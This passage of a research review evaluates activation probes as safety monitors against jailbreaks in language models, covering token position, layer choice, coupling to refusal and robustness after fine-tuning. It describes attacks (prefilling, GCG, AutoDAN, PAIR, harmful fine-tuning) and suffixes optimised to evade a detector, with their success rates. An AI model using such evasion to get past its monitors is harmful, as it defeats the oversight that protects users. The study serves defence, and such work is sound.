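Compliance didn't rise without the template. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as answered rose from 39 with the template to 226 without it, but the share of these that were real compliance fell from 88% to 10%, or from about 34 cases to about 23. The rest of the 226 were mostly outputs that contained neither a refusal nor help.

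According to Mishra and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues used the run without the template to label requests as answered when clustering vectors at the last request token. But the vector at that position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so deleting the template can't change it. If a harmful request that the model normally refuses is labelled "answered" because the output became incoherent, its vector is the same as before and would naturally lie near those of the other refused harmful requests. The clustering at the last request token is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and a fair test has to take its labels from runs with the full template.

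The template may still matter despite this objection. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed that models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region when making safety decisions. They found this pattern in various aligned models and linked it to vulnerability to jailbreaks. They report that detaching safety mechanisms from the template region is a promising way to reduce that vulnerability.

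### Fifteen models compared with one another

Mishra and colleagues took their labels from runs with the full template and tested both positions. They used 15 open chat models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They built 38 readers, 19 for each position, including versions of Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and four directions designed to track refusal. Some readers differed only in their training examples.

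For the main test of coupling, they assembled 1,048 prompts, 410 harmful and 638 harmless, from sources that no reader had been trained on, and recorded which prompts each model refused. Each model refused between 198 and 340 of the harmful prompts and between 23 and 123 of the harmless ones, so both groups contained enough refusals and answers to compare.

The test also requires models to disagree with one another for reasons other than chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, provide good evidence that they do. They gave the same safety training to small models from different pretraining runs, sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. These failure rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, compared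 with 0.811 between two models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds. The models had at most a billion parameters, but the result suggests that a model's pattern of refusals is a stable property that a probe could detect.

Mishra and colleagues obtained these median results for Latent Guard with its original training recipe:

| Measure | Last request token | Last template token |
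|---|---|---|
| AUROC for harmfulness | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| AUROC for the model's own refusals | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Refused against answered, harmful prompts | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| The same at equal consensus | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Refused against answered, harmless prompts | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| The same at equal consensus | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Change in the odds of refusal per standard deviation of the score, at equal harm and consensus | × 1.15 | × 4.9 |
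| Disagreement statistic Π | +0.04 | +0.23 |

The first row shows that Latent Guard detects harm better at the last template token, which by itself favors reading there. The other rows show the further effects of that choice.

At the last request token, the probe scores a refused harmful prompt above an answered one 71% of the time. This is weaker evidence of coupling than it appears, because a classifier that only counts words, trained on the same 200 examples, reaches 62% without access to the model. When Mishra and colleagues held consensus equal, the probe's figure dropped to 59%, and it was clearly above chance in only 6 of the 15 models. The disagreement statistic was only +0.04.

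At the last template token, the same comparison gave 76%, clearly above chance in 14 models, and the disagreement statistic was +0.23. On these prompts, the statistic reaches +0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal, so Latent Guard carries about half as much of this model-specific signal. This result also shows that the tests can detect coupling when it is present, which makes the low figures at the last request token more credible.

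A harmless request for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay shows the difference. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it only at the last request token, apparently because of the violent word. Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the last template token, where the score matched the model's mistake.

Zhao and colleagues raised the explanation that the model misjudges harmfulness, which could apply here too. If each model refused according to its own standard of harm, a score that tracked that standard would also have a positive Π. Whether a score tracks the model's judgment of harm or reads its decision to refuse matters less for someone who wants a second safeguard than for a theory of how refusal works. A score that falls because the model has misjudged a request fails together with the refusal, just as a score that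 reads the decision does.

### What remains of the decision at the last request token

The signal at the last request token still partly tracks the model's decision to refuse. The 95% interval for its disagreement statistic runs from 0.02 to 0.06, which excludes zero. The coupling is most noticeable on harmless prompts, where controlling for consensus didn't reduce it. In six models, Latent Guard still gave higher scores to the harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused. The six are Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-27B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Mishra and colleagues describe as mostly strong refusers.

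This remaining coupling matters because part of Latent Guard's appeal was that it might recognise harmless requests that a model refuses by mistake. In these six models, the score tends to be higher for harmless requests that the model refuses than for those it answers. The decision to refuse may begin to form before the template, or these models may represent certain harmless requests as more harmful than other models do, which would raise both the score and the chance of a refusal. The tests can't separate the two explanations.

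The remaining coupling is small, however, even for readers designed to detect it. Mishra and colleagues also tested all 38 readers on 2,248 reworded requests, where Π tends to be larger. At the last request token, every reader, including the four refusal directions, had a Π between 0.05 and 0.15. At the last template token, the same kinds of refusal direction reached 0.44 to 0.48. Readers trained on refused and answered prompts should have had a larger Π at the last request token if a strong model-specific decision were already present there in a simple form.

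Π would still miss a plan that all the models share. The study also didn't test any position between the last request token and the last template token, so it doesn't show at which template token the decision appears.

### The template token as a narrow channel

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which studies a related question, suggests why the decision is so prominent in the template. It examines the control token at the handover from the template to the model's answer. This was the token just before the assistant's header in three ordinary chat models, and the final token of the prompt in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. Activations at this token vary along few directions. The participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of such directions, was between 8.6 and 14.7 in the four models. At tokens that carry the content of a request,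 it was above 33 in each of the three ordinary chat models.

In such a narrow channel, the angle between two directions is harder to interpret. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, but in a space of about 15 they often aren't. For OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson estimated that the cosine between unrelated directions could be as high as 0.41 by chance. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.10 with the direction separating moments before the model approved of something from moments before it disapproved. The figures for Llama were similar, but for Qwen the gap between the two numbers was small and depended on how the activations were scaled.

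This supports a version of premise 1, because a model can represent a moral judgment separately from refusal even when both appear at the same template token. But a moral judgment differs from a harm reading and may relate to refusal differently.

Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests in OLMo-3 and measured how much the tendency to refuse changed. Swapping a single harm direction had some effect on refusal. Swapping a wider set of moral directions added little to that effect, although it kept increasing the effect on moral judgment. OLMo-3's refusals therefore seem to depend on the harm representation and much less on broader moral content. This causal test covered 42 pairs of requests in one model. A comparison across models suggested that Llama's refusals do depend on broader moral content.

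A model can represent harmfulness and refusal separately and still use the first to determine the second. If a jailbreak disrupts only that second step, the harmfulness representation stays intact, and a probe at the last request token can still catch the request. A jailbreak that weakens the harmfulness representation itself lowers the probe's reading and is likely to weaken the refusal too. Moving the probe back a few tokens, from the last template token to the last request token, therefore protects it only against jailbreaks that leave the harmfulness representation intact.

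### How training can outweigh position

The results so far suggest a simple rule, in which probes at the last template token read the decision and probes at the last request token mostly don't. Mishra and colleagues found an important exception. They trained linear probes at the last template token on larger sets of examples, which they labelled for harmfulness without regard to what the model did. These sets also contained less obvious kinds of harm and harmless requests that sound harmful. As the sets grew, the probes' coupling fell:

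| Reader at the last template token | Π with 100 examples per class | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Latent Guard | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Both detectors use the same training examples, but in different ways. Suppose activations at the last template token have two entries. The first is 4 if the model is about to refuse and 0 if it isn't, and the second is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose also that the model refuses 80% of the harmful training requests and 20% of the harmless ones. The average activation is then (3.2, 1) for harmful requests and (0.8, 0) for harmless ones, so the difference is (2.4, 1).

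Refusal dominates this direction. A harmful request that the model answers, at (0, 1), scores 1 along it, while a harmless request that the model refuses, at (4, 0), scores 9.6. Adding more examples in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the averages would stay the same.

A fitted probe can use weights that don't come from the averages. To label all four kinds of request correctly, it has to put its weight on the second entry, because the first is wrong whenever the model makes a mistake. With weights of (0, 1), the harmful request that the model answers scores 1 and the harmless request that it refuses scores 0. This works only if the training set contains enough of the model's mistakes. The original recipe's training set contains none, so the first entry separates the classes perfectly and training does not push the probe to ignore it.

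Real activations are messier, but the probes' weights changed as expected from this example. With the original 200 examples, the linear probe's direction at the last template token was almost identical to the difference between the two averages, with a cosine of 1.000. With 2,000 examples per class, the cosine was 0.21. The last template token must therefore still carry information about harm alongside the decision. However, Mishra and colleagues found that as the probes lost their coupling, they also lost their advantage over the model's own refusals.

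Position still matters a lot, because it determines what a probe reads when its training examples don't separate harm from refusal, as in Latent Guard's original recipe. But a designer can't infer from position alone whether a probe is coupled to the model's refusals or independent of them. With 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe at the last template token had a Π of 0.12, within the 0.05 to 0.15 range that Mishra and colleagues found at the last request token.

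## Early, middle and late layers

A designer might also be able to avoid reading the model's decision by probing an earlier layer. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so if a model computes its refusal in layer 20, the vector that a probe reads after layer 10 can't contain that refusal.

A probe at layer 10 can still fail together with a refusal computed at layer 20, because layer 20 works from what layer 10 passes on. The earlier probe adds protection only if the jailbreak acts after layer 10 and layer 10 already represents harm well enough for the probe to detect it.

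### Where the decision appears at the last template token

Mishra and colleagues looked for the decision by applying Latent Guard separately to each layer of their 15 models, then grouped the results by relative depth.

On the reworded requests, layers below a relative depth of about 0.4 at the last template token were no more coupled to the model's decision than the last request token was. The disagreement statistic Π began to rise at a depth of 0.4 to 0.5, which would be about layers 13 to 16 in a 32-layer model such as Llama-3-8B. In the last layers, Π came close to its value for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. On the other test set, which has 1,048 prompts, Π was at most 0.01 below a depth of 0.3 and between 0.23 and 0.26 above 0.7.

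No uncoupled layer at either position outperformed the model's refusals, however. Mishra and colleagues also computed the matched-rate gain Δ for each layer, and the gain began where the coupling began.

One reason may be that early layers at this position contain little information about the request. Before the first layer, every request gets the same score there, so Π is 0 even though the probe detects nothing. A low Π in an early layer can therefore mean either that the layer represents harm independently of the decision or that it doesn't yet represent much.

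One variant of Latent Guard skips the first quarter of the layers and rescales each entry of the activations. At the last request token, with the original training examples, it caught 29% of the harmful reworded requests at the refusal's false-alarm rate, compared with 23% for the standard version. Its Π was also higher, at 0.12 instead of 0.05. Leaving out the early layers may therefore improve detection while adding some coupling, although the rescaling could account for part of both changes.

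The layer-by-layer results don't rule out using an early-layer probe as a second safeguard. A detector that is no more accurate than the model's refusals can still catch some harmful requests that the model answers. The results also cover only one kind of detector, which uses 200 training examples in which harmfulness and refusal coincide. A probe with fitted weights and more varied examples might extract more information from the same early layers. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that early layers contain a more accurate judgment of harm, which the model then fails to act on.

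### Why the harmfulness and refusal directions separate in late layers

*HARC* seems to favour late layers instead. Using 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, it took the harmfulness direction from the last request token and the refusal direction from the last template token, and compared the two at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between them was highest near layer 12 (relative depth 0.38) and lowest in layers 20 to 28 (0.63 to 0.88). A designer who wanted a harmfulness direction far from the refusal direction would choose one of these late layers, but Mishra and colleagues found the strongest coupling there.

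Both findings can be true because the papers measure different things. *HARC* compares directions from two positions, while Mishra and colleagues relate a score at one position to the model's behaviour. Suppose that in a late layer the average difference between harmful and harmless requests is (4, 0) at the last request token and (0, 4) at the last template token. The cosine between these directions is 0, but a detector that reads the second entry at the last template token could still predict every refusal.

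Neither paper tests why the directions separate, but next-token prediction may explain it. In the late layers, the vector at each position increasingly reflects the next token. At the last template token, the next token is the first token of the answer, so harmful and harmless requests should differ there mainly in whether the model is about to open with "Sorry" or "Sure". At the last request token, the next token is normally the start of the template, which is the same for both kinds of request. The two directions would then separate in the late layers, where a score at the last template token would also follow the decision most closely.

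The peak near layer 12 also fits this explanation. It comes just before the depth at which Mishra and colleagues see coupling begin. If the decision hasn't yet reached the last template token, the "refusal direction" at that layer may mostly consist of information about harm that attention has copied from the request, which would make it resemble the harmfulness direction. This is an inference, partly because Llama-3.1-8B wasn't one of the 15 models Mishra and colleagues tested.

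In Qwen-2.5-7B, *HARC* found cosines between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, without the peak in the middle layers that Llama shows. Across five model families, the paper reports the clearest separation between the two directions in Llama and Gemma and describes Qwen and Mistral as more entangled, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's low cosines. A layer that works well in one family may therefore be a poor choice in another. Model size seems to matter less. *HARC* scored each layer by how well the directions separated, including similar directions from the answer's tokens, and the scores for Llama's 8B and 70B versions largely matched at equal relative depth.

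### How early a probe can recognise a refusable request

Some evidence suggests that refusal is readable much earlier than a depth of 0.4. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate linear probe after every layer of three models, at the final token of the prompt. Each probe was trained to separate about 5,000 "refusable" requests from 5,000 harmless ones. To keep the probes from relying on style, the study used a language model to rewrite harmful requests in the style of harmless ones and vice versa. It also kept closely similar requests together in either the training or the test data.

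| Model | Layers | Accuracy after layer 1 | First layer above 95% | Best layer in the first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 88.9% | 4 (depth 0.14) | 10 (depth 0.36), 99.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 36 | 89.0% | 8 (depth 0.22) | 17 (depth 0.47), 99.2% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 64 | 88.2% | 6 (depth 0.09) | 32 (depth 0.50), 99.5% |

These probes may detect harmfulness rather than a decision to refuse. The refusable requests came from public collections of harmful requests. Collu and colleagues removed borderline cases by checking whether an aligned language model refused them, but they didn't label each request by whether the probed model itself refused it. Because harmfulness and refusal coincide in the data, a probe that detects only harmfulness can score close to 100%. Collu and colleagues acknowledge that models differ in what they refuse and that this may contribute to the high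 accuracy in early layers.

The table and the layer-by-layer results from Mishra and colleagues together suggest that a model's early layers contain enough information to recognise the kind of request that aligned models refuse, while information about whether the model itself will refuse appears around the middle layers. The early recognition may depend largely on vocabulary. After one layer, attention has moved information between positions only once, yet the probes are already almost 90% accurate. Mishra and colleagues also found that a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on ordinary test requests.

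Accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing a layer. In the two smaller models, it changes by only about one percentage point between the best layer in the first half and the last layer. Mishra and colleagues found that Latent Guard went from almost no coupling to strong coupling over much the same range of layers.

### Tracing refusal across layers and tokens

The depth at which a model processes a piece of information may also depend on the token position. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, mapped layers and positions together with causal tracing, a method that copies activations from one run of a model into another. Their main example has three steps:

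1. They run the model on "How to make a bomb?" and save its activations.
2. They run it on "How to make a cake?" and, at one token position, replace the activations in three adjacent layers with the saved ones.
3. They check whether the model now refuses to explain how to make a cake.

They repeated this for every position and group of layers in Qwen2.5-3B. Copying activations at "How to make a" changed nothing, because the two requests have identical vectors up to that point. At the word "bomb", copying had a strong effect from the early layers onward. At the question mark, it had almost no effect in early layers and its strongest effect in the middle ones. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one.

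Tests with more requests gave similar results. Across 40 pairs of requests, the layers with the largest effect were deeper at each later token. In another test with 160 pairs, copying activations at the best layers at the token after the harmful word made Llama-3.2-3B refuse more than 60% of the harmless requests. Copying them at the final token made it refuse about 30%.

Hu and colleagues call this pattern a refusal trajectory and argue that the model constructs its refusal in the middle of the sequence. The evidence fits a representation of harm equally well. Copying the activations for "bomb" into the cake request gives later layers the information that the request is about a bomb, and a model that refuses such requests will then refuse this one. In the example, the question mark is also the last request token, where Zhao and colleagues located harmfulness. Hu and colleagues acknowledge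 that although the copied activations are sufficient to cause a refusal, tracing doesn't fully identify which components are necessary. It would be better for a second safeguard if the trajectory represented harm rather than refusal.

### SALO

Hu and colleagues built a detector on these results, called SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator). It reads layers 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at every token of the prompt. Small filters slide across the grid of layers and tokens, each covering three adjacent layers and two, three or five adjacent tokens. SALO keeps the highest response of each filter and combines them into a score.

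The researchers trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts, after removing those marked as jailbreaks, then tested it on three attacks. Prefilling writes the first words of the answer for the model, so that it starts by agreeing. GCG appends an optimised suffix to the request. AutoDAN evolves a fluent jailbreak text that contains the request. The researchers set SALO's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests in the XSTest test set.

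The table compares SALO with a linear probe and with the models' own resistance, which is the share of attacks that failed with no detector in place. The last column is calculated from the other figures. On GCG with Qwen, for example, 28.8% of attacks succeeded and SALO missed 11.7% of all attacks. Even if every attack it missed was successful, SALO flagged at least 59% of the successful ones (1 − 11.7/28.8).

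| Attack and model | Failed with no detector | Flagged by linear probe | Flagged by SALO | Successful attacks flagged by SALO, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, Qwen | 24.8% | 96.5% | 99.4% | 99% |
| Prefilling, Mistral | 15.0% | 68.1% | 99.4% | 99% |
| Prefilling, Llama | 39.8% | 87.3% | 98.8% | 98% |
| GCG, Qwen | 71.2% | 82.9% | 88.3% | 59% |
| GCG, Mistral | 44.6% | 71.0% | 96.5% | 94% |
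| GCG, Llama | 88.3% | 64.2% | 85.4% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, Qwen | 55.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 97% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral | 3.2% | 32.0% | 98.8% | 99% |
| AutoDAN, Llama | 54.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100% |

SALO clearly catches many requests that these models answer. The exception is GCG on Llama, where, based on the figures, SALO could have caught anywhere from none to all of the successful attacks. The linear probe also does well in several rows, so SALO's advantage depends heavily on the model and the attack.

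Prefilling and GCG add text after the request. That text can't change the activations at the request's own tokens, so the pattern the request produced there is still present when the added text suppresses the refusal at the end. This doesn't hold for AutoDAN, which can put text before the request as well as after it. Hu and colleagues also tested a difference-of-means direction at the last token alone. On Qwen, it flagged 50% of plain harmful requests but none of the GCG prompts.

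The high detection rates may partly reflect how unusual the attack prompts are. Hu and colleagues also tested a detector that averages the activations over all tokens and applies a difference-of-means direction to the average. On Llama, it did no better than chance on XSTest (AUROC 0.49) and flagged only 32% of plain harmful requests, but it flagged every prompt from all three attacks. A detector can therefore get a perfect score on the attack prompts without detecting harm. SALO does much better on XSTest (AUROC 0.93 to 0.95), so it must detect more than an odd format. A stricter test would add the same suffixes and jailbreak texts to harmless requests and count the false alarms.

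In a smaller experiment that measured successful attacks directly, Hu and colleagues ran GCG against Qwen2.5-7B with 70 harmful requests and got harmful answers to 18. SALO flagged 17 of those. When they also optimised the suffixes to evade SALO, its detection rate over all 70 prompts fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, but only about five prompts still produced harmful answers, and SALO missed only one of these. Many of the new suffixes garbled the request so badly that the model answered a different question. This attack gave evasion five times the weight of the jailbreak and ran for only 50 steps, so a longer or better balanced attack might succeed more often.

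### Reading several layers at once

SALO reads 11 layers, and some detectors read every layer of the model. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and trained a linear probe on it. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

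In this test, an attack succeeded only if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe failed to flag the exchange. Refused requests couldn't contribute to the result, so the extra layers must have helped on exchanges with harmful answers. But the probe also reads the answer as the model writes it, so the extra layers may have made it better at recognising harmful answers without making its reading of the request any more independent of the refusal.

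Reading more layers adds little computation. A linear probe needs about 2Ld arithmetic operations per token, where L is the number of layers and d is the length of each activation vector. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, where the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

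*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* describes Sentinel, a detector that reads only a few intermediate layers. Liu, He and colleagues trained a separate small neural network on the last token's activations at each layer. They then chose intermediate layers whose networks responded differently to various attacks, and combined the outputs with a logistic regression. They report that Sentinel missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did, and that its accuracy stayed above 94% under attack. They argue that many jailbreaks succeed because later layers weaken or override a harm signal present in the middle layers. If so, a detector that includes the middle layers should catch some harmful requests that the model answers.

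How a detector combines the layers matters as well as how many it reads. At the last request token, Mishra and colleagues compared three detectors trained on 2,000 examples per class, and measured how well they ranked harmful reworded requests above harmless ones:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, averaged over all layers | 0.65 |
| Difference of means at one selected layer | 0.74 |
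| Fitted weights at one selected layer | 0.81 |

Extra layers helped Cunningham and colleagues but not Latent Guard, possibly because a fitted probe can give uninformative layers almost no weight and Latent Guard's average can't. SALO also did worse with too few layers. When Hu and colleagues narrowed its window on Qwen from layers 10 to 20 to layers 10 to 15, its AUROC on XSTest fell from 0.95 to 0.86, although it still flagged at least 86% of the prompts from each attack.

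### Accuracy or independence

Extra layers can make a probe more accurate without making it more independent. Suppose each of k layers gives a harm reading with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two layers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / k.

Averaging four layers reduces the variance by 37.5% if the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, but by only 7.5% if ρ = 0.9. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their errors are probably similar. This is a good reason for Sentinel to choose layers that respond differently.

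Averaging more layers doesn't remove the first term, which is the error that all the layers share. Wording that makes the whole model treat a harmful request as harmless can cause such an error. In *HARC*, the rewriting attack PAIR did this to Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the harm reading below zero in nearly every layer. Sentinel's method of selecting layers doesn't remove the shared error either, because layers can respond differently from one another and still all fail when the model fails to refuse.

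Unlike an average, a fitted probe can subtract the decision to refuse. If one layer's reading is the sum of harm and that decision, and another layer's reading is the decision alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves harm. As with a single-layer probe, the fitted probe will learn to separate harm from the decision only if its training examples include enough of the model's mistakes. Otherwise, extra layers just give it more places to pick up the decision.

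Both of these outcomes can improve detection rates, so those rates can't distinguish between them. A direct test would be to train two probes of the same kind on the same examples, one reading a single layer and the other reading several, and compare their values of Π.

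## What probes still read after refusal has been weakened or removed

Premise 3 is that whatever defeats the refusal leaves the model's representation of harm intact. One way to test this is to change the model and keep the requests the same. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) often weakens refusal as a side effect, while abliteration removes it on purpose. If a frozen probe, trained on the original model and not retrained, still flags the same requests in the changed model, its reading didn't depend on whatever the change damaged.

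In Cao and colleagues' example of the side effect, Llama-3.1-8B initially refuses to explain how to rob a bank. It starts planning the robbery after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, but still refuses after the same amount of training on math word problems. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the Alpaca-trained model has stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or still distinguishes them but refuses less often.

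### Frozen probes on 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, three times on each of five harmless datasets. They made these 120 versions with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They also trained all the weights of two of the models on three of the datasets, which gave another 18 versions. The study counts refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that the model answers rises by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. General instruction data caused most of the weakening, while mathematics and medical questions caused little, except that the mathematics problems weakened refusal in OLMo-2-13B.

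The researchers trained two linear probes for every layer of each original model, one at the last token of the request and one at the last token of the template. They used 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests for training and 288 of each for testing. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions of the models.

These probes rank the test requests almost perfectly, so AUROC leaves little room to see a change. Cao and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the scores of the two groups lie:

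d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation,

retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the original model.

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group. Suppose harmful requests average 5 in the original model and harmless ones average −5, with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 10. After fine-tuning, the harmful average drops to 1, the harmless one stays at −5, and the standard deviation grows to 1.5. Now d′ is 4 and retention is 0.4. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is still above 0.99, but a threshold of 0 misses about a quarter of the harmful requests.

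The study summarises each model by its median retention over layers at relative depths from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Result | Last request token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Median retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retention where it didn't | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, where refusal weakened | At most 3% | Median 39% |
| Rank correlation between retention and the rise in answered harmful requests | 0.16 | −0.87 |

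At the last request token, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions. The most compliant version, of Ministral-8B, answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. Since the frozen probe missed at most 3% of all harmful requests, it must have caught at least 96% of the ones this model answered. The probe therefore mostly kept working on requests where refusal failed, as a second safeguard needs to.

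Where refusal weakened, the activations at this token moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the original harmful and harmless averages, but the separation along the probe's direction remained.

At the last template token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests did not move. No harmless request crossed the old threshold in any version, so all of the probe's new errors were harmful requests it missed. Within each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusal retained less than every version whose refusal was not weakened.

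The drift was also largest for the requests a model went on to answer. On a scale where 0 is the original harmless average and 1 is the original harmful average, the median position at the last template token was 0.39 for answered requests and 0.62 for refused ones. At the last request token, the answered requests were still at 0.95. The original scores gave little indication of which requests the new version would answer, so the answered ones weren't simply those the original model had scored as borderline.

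One request asked Llama-3.1-8B for tools to scrape email addresses. After training on Alpaca, the model answered it. The request's position fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the last template token but rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90, at the last request token. The position at the template token doesn't completely determine the response, however. For a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, it fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model still declined.

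### Where and when the template reading changes

At the last request token, retention stayed near 1 at every depth. At the last template token, retention was lowest in the last third of the layers. Versions with and without weakened refusal began to diverge there at relative depths from 0.30 in OLMo-2-13B to 0.69 in Qwen3-32B. That range includes the depth of 0.4 to 0.5 at which Mishra and colleagues saw coupling to the model's decision begin. The two studies used different methods, so their agreement is good evidence that a probe at the last template token starts to depend on the decision around the middle of the network.

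The template reading also changes early in training. In 22 LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template token was already 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final value of 0.45. By then, the share of harmful requests answered had risen by 9 percentage points, out of an eventual rise of 22. This order is consistent with the change at the template token causing the loss of refusal, but Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

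### What the controls rule out

Several things other than a loss of refusal could explain the difference between the two tokens, and the study tests the main ones.

| Median retention | Request token, refusal weakened | Template token, refusal weakened | Template token, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe refitted to each version | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
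| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Pairs of requests with equal word counts | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Matched safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Refitting the linear probe recovers about half of the loss at the last template token. That half came from a change in how the activations encode the information, which a frozen probe can't adjust to. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network, loses less than the linear one.

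The pairs with equal word counts show that the result doesn't come from harmful requests being longer or shorter than harmless ones. Fine-tuning might make almost any information harder to read at the last template token, because it trains the model to produce answers and the model computes an answer's first token there. To test this, Cao and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a request was longer than the median for its group, which has nothing to do with harm (last row). This probe also lost separation at the template token, even where refusal survived.

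General disruption therefore explains part of the loss, but it does not explain why the harm probe retained much less than the length probe where refusal weakened and more where refusal survived. The harm probe's retention also separated weakened from unweakened versions in all eight models, while the length probe's did so in two.

The template probe's behaviour may also come from its training examples, a possibility the controls don't address. Seven of the eight original models answered at most 7.3% of the harmful test requests, so harmfulness and refusal must have nearly coincided in the examples that trained the probes. Training would then have done little to stop a probe at the last template token from relying on the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues reduced a probe's coupling to refusal at this token by using larger and more varied training sets, and a probe trained that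 way might also detect harm more reliably after fine-tuning.

### The weak point: requests from other sources

The harmful and harmless requests in the main test come from different collections, which makes them easier to tell apart. When Cao and colleagues used requests from collections not used to train the probes, AUROC fell even on the original models. It was between 0.83 and 0.96 against ordinary harmless requests, and between 0.67 and 0.93 against OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests written to look harmful.

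The two positions also made opposite kinds of error on the original models. With the threshold from the main test, the probes flagged these shares:

| Requests | Last request token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from unseen sources | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| Harmless, from OR-Bench-Hard | 1–6% | 47–83% |

Aligned models tend to refuse the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, so the template probe's false alarms resemble the models' own mistakes. The request probe avoids most of those false alarms but misses about half to three-quarters of the unseen harmful requests. Part of the difference comes from where the old threshold falls on new data. A lower threshold at the last request token would catch more harmful requests but also raise more false alarms, and the AUROC there can be as low as 0.67, which limits how much a new threshold could help.

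Fine-tuning also did more damage on these requests. Where refusal weakened, the request probe retained a median of 0.84 of its original separation, and its AUROC dropped by up to 0.07. The difference between the tokens remained, but the probe survived nearly perfectly in the main test partly because the requests there were easy to separate.

### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

An attacker can remove refusal more directly by fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Zhao and colleagues reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that this had minimal impact on the harm reading, and they described Latent Guard as robust to such attacks. The much larger study by Cao and colleagues supports the result at the last token of the request, although that study used harmless training data.

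In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for the last template token. They fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples and applied frozen probes to the fine-tuned models. Across 72 measurements, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so the probes still mostly ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones. But the threshold set before fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 60% or less in 49 of the 72 measurements, and accuracy was lowest where the scores had shifted most.

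An operator could try to repair the threshold using only harmless requests, which are easy to collect. When Lee and colleagues did this for four of the models, accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. Their test had 200 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 67%. The repair is therefore unreliable, and a provider whose monitor reads this token should retest it after every round of fine-tuning.

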